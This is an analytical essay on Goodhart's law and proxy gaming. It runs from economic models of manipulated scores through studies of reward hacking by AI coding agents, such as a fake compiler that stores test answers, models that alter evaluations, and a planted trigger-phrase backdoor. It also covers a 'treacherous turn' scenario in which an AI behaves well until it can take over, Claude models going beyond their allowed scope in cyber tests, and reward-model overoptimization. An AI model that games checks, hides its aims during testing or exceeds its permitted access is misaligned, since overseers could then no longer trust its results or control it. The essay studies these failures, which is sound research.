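The loss has no upper limit as k approaches zero. A more capable agent may have a lower k because it can do the same things with less effort. It may also know more ways to game the proxy, and it can use the one with the lowest k. If each method's k is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest of nine averages 0.1 and the lowest of 99 averages 0.01. Blocking the method with the lowest k among those 99 raises the average minimum to only 0.02.

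If every agent has the same k and the regulator knows it, the regulator can subtract 1/k from every score and recover the true values. Hennessy and Goodhart derive this correction for a more general model. The agents gain nothing, but each one still has to game, because an honest agent would score 1/k too low. Each agent therefore wastes 1/(2k), and this waste grows as gaming gets easier.

### When some agents game better than others

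Subtracting the average doesn't work if agents differ in their ability to game. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study a regulator who sees only a manipulated score and can't tell whether a high one reflects quality or skill at gaming. A search engine faces this problem when it can't tell whether a website is relevant or merely good at search engine optimization.

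In their model, the regulator chooses how much weight, β, to give the score. An agent with gaming ability γ, which is 1/k in the model above, then inflates its score by βγ, so more reliance on the score means more gaming. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to gaming ability, whose standard deviation is σ. If the regulator subtracts the average amount of gaming, the mean squared error of its estimates is

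(1 − β)² + σ²β⁴.

The first term is the error from ignoring real differences in quality, and the second is the error from mistaking gaming for quality. The table compares full reliance on the score (β = 1) with two more cautious rules. One is the fixed point, the weight that works best on the data agents produce in response to it. The other is the weight that minimizes error when the regulator allows for how agents will respond. A regulator who ignores the score has an error of 1.

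| Spread of gaming ability (σ) | Full reliance | Fixed point | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If every agent's k falls to a tenth, σ becomes ten times as large. A regulator who keeps relying fully on the score then does 100 times worse, while one who adjusts the score's weight never does worse than with no score. The cautious rules still lose nearly all the benefit of the proxy.

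Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower than the fixed point. At σ = 1, the best weight is 0.59 and the fixed point is 0.68. A small cut below the fixed point hardly affects how well the regulator uses the data, but it means the data are manipulated less. The regulator has to commit to the lower weight, because after the data arrive, a higher weight would fit them better. Competing banks may be unable to commit, since a bank that underuses credit scores loses out to its rivals.

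Repeatedly re-estimating the weight from new data may not reach the fixed point. At σ = 10, a regulator who begins with full reliance finds the scores nearly worthless and cuts the weight to about 0.01. Agents stop gaming, the scores look excellent again, and the regulator raises the weight to 0.99. This cycle repeats forever, with an error of about 96 in every round of high reliance. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, also found in simulations that periodic retraining can converge slowly or not at all.

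Scores may still separate good agents from bad ones after gaming if the better agents can raise their scores more easily. Björkegren and his co-authors describe cases in which manipulation improves predictions because only the people whom the regulator wants are able to do it. The average difficulty of gaming therefore matters less than how that difficulty differs between good and bad agents.

### Strategic classification

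*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a yes-or-no decision in which one player, Jury, publishes a rule, and the other, Contestant, can then alter its attributes, at a cost, before Jury applies the rule. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant games the rule only if doing so costs less than 2. If inflating its score by g costs kg²/2, Contestant would inflate it by up to 2/√k. Reducing k by a factor of 100 therefore allows ten times as much gaming, compared with a hundred times in the earlier model, because Contestant gains nothing from exceeding the threshold.

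One of their examples is a school that considers admitting pupils by the number of books in their home, which correlates with success at school. Parents could respond by buying an attic full of unread books. Suppose the school wants families with more than 50 books, admission is worth 2 to parents, and a book costs 0.1. Parents will buy just under 20 books at most, so the school can set the bar at 70 and admit the same families as before. If books were ten times cheaper, the bar would have to be 250. This hurts the qualified families who have to buy books they won't read.

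Raising the bar works only if higher scores are possible. If everyone can reach full marks on an exam, the school can only admit everyone or no one. All families must also face the same costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs, where the cost of a change is the value of the new state minus the value of the old one, or zero if that is negative. Jury's best strategy is then to set a bar on the cost scale itself, which may mean giving up attributes that predict well but are easy to fake.

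For more general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related hardness result for finding even a locally optimal rule. These results concern the worst case, so a particular regulator's problem may still be easy.

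Losses can be large when the regulator ignores gaming. In an experiment modelled on Hardt and colleagues' setting, *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports that a standard classifier's accuracy fell under gaming from 81% to about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Methods that anticipated gaming came close to the original accuracy on several datasets, even when gaming cost half as much as in the base case.

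The researchers chose the manipulation costs in these experiments, but Björkegren and colleagues measured them in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They used an app to record how participants used their phones, and paid them to change particular habits. Outgoing texts were easier to manipulate than incoming calls. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look, for example, like high earners. When participants knew the rule, predictions from standard methods became 23% worse on average, while predictions that allowed for manipulation costs became about 8% worse. Knowing the costs therefore helped a great deal, although participants could only manipulate the predictions through their own phones.

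### What limits the loss

The cost of gaming limits how much of it an agent does, but this limit weakens directly as the agent becomes more capable. The agent's resources also limit gaming. An agent with k = 0.01 would like to spend 50 on 100 units of gaming, but if it has only 2 to spend, it can do only 20 units. The resource limit holds as long as the agent can't use what it gains to fund more gaming. The damage is limited too, since an agent can't destroy or take what it can't reach.

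A regulator can also stop relying on the proxy. This kept the error in Frankel and Kartik's model from exceeding 1, however well agents gamed the proxy. But the regulator must first notice the gaming and have another basis for its decisions. Stopping also doesn't undo any earlier losses, and a capable agent may hide its gaming or make itself hard to replace.

Fresh measurements of the goal can reveal gaming, and they can also deter it. Suppose the regulator detects gaming with probability p and then charges the agent f for each unit. The agent's gain per unit falls from 1 to 1 − pf, so it chooses

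g = (1 − pf)/k,

or no gaming at all if pf is at least 1. With a penalty of 4 and a 50% chance of detection, gaming doesn't pay even if it costs almost nothing. If greater capability also lowers the chance of detection to 5%, an agent with k = 0.01 chooses 80 units. Deterrence can therefore survive a fall in the cost of gaming, but it requires detection to keep up, and the agent must be unable to escape the penalty.

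Measurements are less useful when the agent can influence them. A second proxy with independent errors corrects for noise, but an agent that knows about it can game both. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping proxies secret, though Garrabrant expects this to fail against superintelligent adversaries. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy works even against ordinary adversaries, because rules leak and people can infer them from past decisions.

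Garrabrant's other idea is to leave an adversary no room to act by choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it very hard. Someone searching for a plan to reach Mars might get one that also builds a superintelligence with its own aims. If they searched only for the fastest plan, that extra step might make such a plan too slow to be chosen. But he stresses that this isn't a good approach, because the fastest trip might well involve acceleration that no passenger could survive.

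### Indifferent and opposed agents

An agent indifferent to the regulator's goal does harm only as a side effect of getting what it wants, while an opposed agent gains from the harm itself. Suppose an agent can inflate the proxy in one of two ways. The harmless one has k = 1, and the other has k = 1.1 and lowers V by 10 for each unit.

An indifferent agent chooses the harmless method because it is slightly easier. An opposed agent also gains 0.1 for every unit of V that the regulator loses, so the damaging method brings it 2 per unit of gaming instead of 1. It chooses that method, games by about 1.8 units and lowers V by about 18. If the regulator stops rewarding the proxy, the indifferent agent stops gaming, but the opposed agent continues at half its previous level and still lowers V by about 9.

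Making a harmful method slightly less attractive can therefore steer an indifferent agent away from it, and abandoning the proxy removes the agent's reason to game it. Neither is enough against an opposed agent with other ways to act. However, the distinction between indifferent and opposed agents is not stable. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats V and W as naturally opposed because they depend on the same resources. A company that has no wish to hurt a fishing village may still take all its fish. The village's loss then depends on how many fish the company wants and can catch.

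### An agent that waits

The regulator in these models knows that agents may be gaming. An opponent the regulator doesn't know about can be far more dangerous, because it can make the evidence look the way the regulator hopes.

Garrabrant's example is an AI system that makes a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it no longer has to. V is doing what people want forever. U is doing what they want in training, where the system lacks the power to take over. W is whatever the system would do with the universe if it could. Behaving well in training gives the system a high U and may lead people to give it the power it needs to achieve W.

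More tests of the same kind don't expose a system that hides its aims. Suppose developers are choosing among 100 systems. Ten want what the developers want, 80 misbehave during tests, and ten have other aims but behave well whenever they lack power, as they do during tests. Testing removes the 80, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of having other aims. A million more tests wouldn't change that. By contrast, a system with a fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each test would have less than a 0.01% chance of passing 10,000 of them.

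A system that behaves well only until it can better serve its own aims by stopping causes no net harm while it waits, because it is doing useful work. Once it stops behaving well, the harm is limited only by what it can reach at the moment it has chosen. The harm therefore doesn't grow gradually with optimization pressure. This strategy requires aims that extend beyond the test, and enough knowledge to tell when behaving well has stopped being useful. It would also fail if developers could measure the system's aims directly, or reproduce in a test the conditions under which it would stop behaving well.

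### Is a trained model an adversary?

Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model without a second agent, because it reinforces answers that score highly, including those that do so by mistake. This can happen even if the language model contains no representation of the reward model. By Garrabrant's definition such a failure isn't adversarial, because nothing in it has a separate goal W. The result can still resemble an attack, because the algorithm, like an attacker, searches for inputs with high scores.

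Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes this kind of training from a design in which the finished system itself aims for high evaluations. In that design, a planner proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the planner aims only for a high score. If people want diamonds, for example, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The planner then has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, whether or not they produce diamonds. Turner thinks a smarter grader won't solve this, because a capable planner can study how it works. He objects to building a system in which one part tries to trick another.

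Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, and the other cares only about what his mother thinks of his work. Both behave well at first, but as the second child comes to understand her better, he finds easier ways to impress her. The first child also makes plans and judges them, but he does not want to mislead his own judgement. Turner argues that reward during training shapes what a model cares about, without necessarily making it care about reward. A model trained on a proxy could therefore turn out like either child.

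Some of his critics reply that the second child isn't trying to be wrong. The child doesn't care whether his mother's opinion is accurate, and would work hard if that impressed her most. They are right, but this indifference gives little protection when a planner searches over many plans. If the grader mistakenly scores some useless plans higher than any useful plan could score, a strong enough planner will choose one of them without any wish to do harm.

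Another reply is that training might give the first child slightly wrong values, and that a very capable agent could do great damage by pursuing them. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out. It removes one reason for a system to seek out errors, but developers still have to instil the right values.

Which limits apply depends on what the model is aiming for. Training that does not search for errors in the reward model exploits only those it happens to reach, and developers can correct the reward model and train again. A model that aims for a high score can look for errors that training never reached, and may find a new one after each correction. If the model has other aims and hides them, a high score is weak evidence of what it will do once the score no longer matters.

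## Whether more capable AI models exploit proxies more

In the simple gaming model above, an agent that can game the proxy with a tenth of the effort does ten times as much gaming, so losses grow with capability. Experiments with AI models have more mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Some count how often a model exploits the proxy, and others measure how far the proxy diverges from the goal. A few incidents also show how much damage one exploit can do.

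These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a coding agent cheats on 10% of its tasks, and each exploit takes the user an hour to repair. A more capable agent cheats on only 1%, but works on systems where each exploit takes 100 hours to repair. The second agent's expected loss per task is ten times as large. The gap might be the same for both if every exploit passes all the tests and does nothing useful.

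### Larger agents in simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to study this question systematically. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulators (traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game) and trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

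One traffic task resembled the earlier example in which cars blocked the on-ramps to raise the average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Only networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller networks.

Greater capability did not hurt performance on the goal when the best way to raise the proxy also raised the goal. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the goal was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and did better on both measures, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane from moving.

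Pan and colleagues also varied capability without changing the size of the network. When they gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, its true reward fell while its proxy reward stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline. Giving the agent in the pandemic simulator better information about infections had a similar but smaller effect.

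These comparisons isolate the effect of capability, because the simulator and the proxy stay the same. But the networks learned everything they knew from one flawed reward, whereas language models learn a great deal about what people want before anyone trains them on a reward. The models in later studies are therefore more like current AI systems, but they often differ in more than capability because developers train them in different ways.

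### Smaller gaps in stronger coding models

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately. Held-out tests combined the features, as real users would, without adding any requirements. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out ones.

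Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the held-out tests, so the gap between their two pass rates was smaller. No model's average gap reached zero. Strength here means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Since the visible scores hardly differ, the gap is roughly 100% minus the held-out score. The result therefore mostly shows that stronger models write better software, not that they cheat less. Most of the failures Zhao and colleagues examined were not deliberate exploits. In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for each kind of query and passed every visible test, but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the parts didn't work together.

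The clearest deliberate exploit was a fake compiler that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure picked the fake one because it had the higher visible score, so both selection and the model's ability contributed to this failure.

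Every model had the same tasks and tests, but the models ran in different software. OpenAI's model used Codex, Anthropic's used Claude Code, and the others used an open-source program. These differences could explain some of the apparent effect of capability. The gap at the 90th percentile also grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models longer projects, the gap may not shrink in practice.

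An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, measures separately how often models exploit a proxy and how large the gap between proxy and goal becomes. Three models used the same search procedure on two kinds of task. In the first, the proxy was the speed of one piece of graphics-processor code, and the goal was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. In the second, the proxy was an algorithm's score on public test cases, and the goal was its score on a full hidden set. Zhao and colleagues counted a hack whenever the proxy improved and the goal didn't, and calculated the gap as the proxy's relative improvement minus the goal's.

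| Model | Hack rate, processor code | Gap, processor code | Hack rate, algorithms | Gap, algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

On processor code, the model with the lowest hack rate had the largest average gap. On algorithms, the models' ranking by hack rate reversed. The error bars are wide, especially for the gaps, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the models. The definition of a hack also includes honest optimizations that didn't help, since a piece of code can become faster without speeding up the program around it.

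More optimization made the problem worse even when the models stayed the same. On the processor tasks, the share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

### How often agents exploit a task they could do honestly

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, counted exploits by thirteen models from four companies on multi-step tasks such as analysing logs, processing data and speeding up programs. The exploits included copying answers from files that were not part of the task, faking intermediate results and altering the evaluation. Each task had a harder version that offered the same opportunities to cheat but required more work to solve honestly. The median successful honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

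| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Capability, at least as measured by success on these tasks, is a poor predictor of how often a model exploits them. Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but only o3 exploited the standard tasks. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

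Training seems to matter more than capability. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but V3's later training relied mostly on examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's. Thaman cautions that the two models differ in their whole later training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

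Comparing each model on easier and harder tasks is a better-controlled test, because the model and the available exploits stay the same while honest work becomes more difficult. The exploit rate rose on the harder tasks for all 13 models. For models that started near zero, each increase is too small to be reliable on its own, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on harder ones.

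### Larger models trained on the same flawed reward

Training small and large models on the same exploitable reward isolates the effect of size. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this with programming problems in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. The reward was the share of tests passed, and three known flaws in the tests let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete set of tests represented the goal. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

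With the same problems, reward and training budget, the final hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this pattern as threshold-like. Three sizes are too few to establish a threshold, and the figures fit a steady rise equally well, with an increase of about 18 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and 17 between the last two. The 7-billion figures also seem to come from a base model and the 14-billion figures from a model already trained to follow instructions, which may account for part of the second increase.

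Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the flaws. They showed each model programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones, then asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite failing the task. The smallest model's answers scored highly on all three questions for 10% of the programs, compared with 62% and 78% for the larger models.

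Models that understood a flaw didn't always exploit it. An instruction-trained version of Llama 3 had the highest understanding score in the size and family comparisons, 0.82, but a hack rate of only 48%. In another experiment, the researchers began using the complete tests to reward a 14-billion-parameter model that was already hacking 40% of the time. Its hack rate fell to 3%, but its understanding score hardly changed. The low hack rate was a poor measure of what the model could do, because when the researchers restored the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% within 22 training steps, compared with 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

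The model size at which exploitation begins probably depends on how hard the exploit is to find. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds. The models received one reward, while a second, hidden reward measured what the designers wanted. Training widened the difference between the two rewards at every model size.

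Çağatan and Zhao also tested four stronger models in the grid worlds, without training them there, and found no simple trend. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one tile to collect points, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B completed laps. In another world, the same Qwen model got an excellent safety score because it mistook the tile that would interrupt it for an item to collect and walked into it. A model can therefore score well because it misunderstands the situation, and a more capable model might not make the same mistake.

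### The cost of correcting larger models

A problem that becomes more common with size may still be easy to fix. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the effort of correcting a problem grows with the number of parameters N. The assumed relation is

effort = a · N^α,

where a and α are constants for a given problem and method. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale registered the analysis and decision rules before running the main experiments, which used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the same corrective training recipe and target at every size. Effort here is the computing power spent on correction.

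| Problem | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | α, with interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |
| Choosing false answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Stating risky dispositions, such as seeking power | 37% to 48%, no clear trend | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |

With an exponent of 0.48, a model ten times as large needs about three times as much corrective computing. For agreement with users, the interval includes 1, so it is unclear whether corrective computing grows more slowly than model size. The result for false answers is overly favorable because larger models began closer to the target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent was 0.57.

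None of this measures reward hacking, for which Canale only lists mixed results from earlier work. The models hadn't been trained on human preferences yet, so the rise in agreement with users didn't come from optimizing a reward model. The rise is still relevant because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model can learn that preference.

Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a trigger phrase. Corrective training that included the phrase removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples at all five model sizes tested. Without the phrase, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Being able to correct a known exploit with few examples therefore doesn't help much with exploits that nobody has found.

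### Why these results can all be true

A capable model has less need for exploits on tasks it can do, and is better at finding them on tasks it can't. Let h be the chance that honest work earns the reward, f the chance that the model finds an exploit when honest work fails, and w the chance that it uses an exploit it has found. Then

exploit rate = (1 − h) · f · w.

Greater capability increases both h and f, so it can raise or lower the exploit rate. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes the models use every exploit they find, so w = 1.

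| | Honest work succeeds (h) | Finds an exploit (f) | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, easy task | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Stronger model, easy task | 98% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Weaker model, hard task | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Stronger model, hard task | 30% | 60% | 42% |

The stronger model exploits the proxy about a quarter as often as the weaker one on the easy task, but more than four times as often on the hard task. If training reduced w to 10%, the stronger model's exploitation rate on the hard task would fall to 4.2%.

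The SpecBench results mainly reflect the increase in h, since stronger models did more of the real work. Thaman's harder tasks lowered h while leaving the exploits in place, and exploit rates rose. Beigi and colleagues' larger models were better at recognising flaws, which fits a higher f. The contrast between Opus 4.5 and o3 probably comes mostly from a difference in w. Developers can also lower f by removing opportunities for exploits. When Thaman restricted access to files and strengthened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed.

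The formula leaves out exploits that a model uses even though it could do the work honestly. In one of Thaman's examples, o3 copied an answer from a file in two steps instead of searching a log in about eight, but it solved the task honestly when the file was unavailable. Training can also lead a model to replace honest work with exploits. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, the pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% and then fell to 12% as hacking became dominant. An exploit that almost always earns the reward can displace honest work that succeeds half the time. Greater capability prevents this only if honest work becomes about as reliable as cheating and takes about as little effort.

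### What this means for adversarial losses

The gaming model assumed that an agent always gains by inflating the proxy, whatever it could achieve honestly. But when honest work already earns the full reward, the agent gains nothing by exploiting the proxy, so making exploits easier doesn't increase the loss. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that more capable models exploit proxies more often. Gao and colleagues also found that over-optimization depended little on the size of the model being trained. Capability more plausibly increases the harm a model could do if it did exploit the proxy.

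This gives little reassurance about an agent with other aims. Such an agent may game the proxy even when it could easily do the task. If it waits for a better moment, it could have an exploit rate of zero in all these benchmarks. None of the benchmarks was designed to detect such an agent. The closest comparison is Canale's planted behaviour, which mostly survived training by someone who didn't know the trigger.

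The damage from one exploit also depends on what the model can access. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute said no harm resulted.

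Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. These counts don't give a reliable rate for such behaviour, because the search included a wide range of activity and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

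In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and thought Anthropic's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

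A judgement that rests on models' limited capabilities has to be made again as models improve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The behaviour of Pan and colleagues' agents changed in this way with four of their nine proxies.

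## Which mechanism dominates in training on a learned reward

In most of the experiments on capability, the proxy was a set of tests or a hand-written reward, so researchers could look for the flaw a model had exploited. A reward model learned from preferences is harder to inspect, so when training on one goes wrong, we mostly have to infer the mechanism from how performance on the true goal changes as optimization pressure increases.

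### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Its score is the gold reward, which stands in for the goal V. In each pair of answers from the initial language model, they marked the one with the higher gold reward as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each one.

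The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Researchers call this decline overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold reward is roughly

d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and vanishes at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it vanishes at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The second formula fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

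Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier on the same curve, though this may depend on the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. But the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that size alone does not make overoptimization worse, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and both models could only write answers.

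### What the slope and the bend mean

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If its slope is a, then under best-of-n the overestimate is

(a − α)d + βd².

Gao and colleagues attribute the first term to regressional Goodhart, because independent normal noise lowers the slope of the gold reward without bending the curve. They attribute the second mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization favours answers unlike the reward model's training data. They expect causal failure to look like regressional failure in these curves, and they consider their models too weak for adversarial failure.

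The next table uses invented values (a = 1, α = 0.8, β = 0.15) to show how the balance changes.

| Candidates | Proxy gain | Lost to the lower slope | Lost to the bend | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 1.03 |

Here the bend accounts for most of the overestimate from about 15 candidates on, but the gold reward keeps rising until about 3,300 candidates. Extremal failure can therefore be the larger source of error long before it starts to lower the gold reward.

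The attribution is plausible, but Gao and colleagues didn't test it. They could not fit the proxy scores well with a straight line, so the split between the two terms is only approximate. The bend could also come from larger errors on bad answers, which can cause a decline even when no input is unfamiliar. Under best-of-n, every answer comes from the same model that wrote the answers in the training comparisons, so the selected answers are rare but not necessarily of a new kind.

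Gao and colleagues also write that the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility in the limit, but they infer this from the formula rather than measuring it. With the invented values above, the gain would vanish only at about 28 nats, which would take some 6 trillion candidates, and the experiment stopped at 60,000. The formula must also fail eventually, because a network that scores texts of limited length has a lowest possible score. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial model than best-of-n can, but its formula was also fitted only to the range they tested.

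### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the answers suit any given prompt. The KL bound for thin tails also applies here, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

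The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the optimizer can't do better on average than the best of those 2pM, and its gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). For large budgets, one method achieves a gain within a factor of √2 of this limit. It compares about √(2M) answers with one another, which uses up M comparisons and gives their full ranking, then chooses the best of the roughly p√(2M) that suit the prompt.

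The test of this law used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's peak was the highest average gold reward it reached on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. However, log M did about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

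The gain grows very slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

These results don't cover the decline after the peak. Aouad and colleagues fitted the law only to the best result for each proxy, so the fit would be the same whether the gold reward then fell steeply or stayed flat. They also plotted full curves for some of the smallest proxies, but proposed no law for what happens after the peak. The theory doesn't predict a decline either. Its ideal proxy is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons, and maximizing a posterior mean like this can't lower the average gold reward. Missing information therefore explains why the gain stops growing, but a decline requires a reward model whose predictions are wrong given the data it has.

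### Curves of other shapes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes four ways the gold reward can change as best-of-n draws more candidates: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Plotting the average gold reward of ordinary answers against their proxy-score percentile shows which pattern applies.

Suppose a proxy ranks answers so that their gold reward rises evenly from 0 at the bottom to 0.95 at the 95th percentile, but the top 5% have a gold reward of 0. This proxy ranks about 90% of pairs correctly. A random answer has an average gold reward of 0.45. Best-of-4 raises the average to 0.62, but with 14 or more candidates, best-of-n does worse than a random pick.

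The paper presents a theorem that the four shapes are the only possibilities when the gold reward is bounded. The theorem needs another condition, such as that the plotted curve turns at most once. Without it, the earlier scoring glitch is a counterexample, because its goal value rises, falls and rises again even if we cap V at plus or minus 5. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. With the extra condition, the classification is useful, and a developer who has both scores for one large pool of answers can calculate the best n directly.

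The quality of the proxy also affects the shape. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compared a learned verifier with one that runs the program. The first test used short programs built from six arithmetic operations, and the gold reward was the share of eight test cases a program got right. The learned verifier predicted this score without running the program, from its length and how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations occurred.

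A randomly picked program scored 0.079. Choosing among 2,048 candidates by execution raised the score to 0.83. Choosing by the learned verifier worked best with around 512 candidates, and with 2,048 the score fell to 0.10. Stronger selection therefore cancelled most of the verifier's gain but still did slightly better than a random pick.
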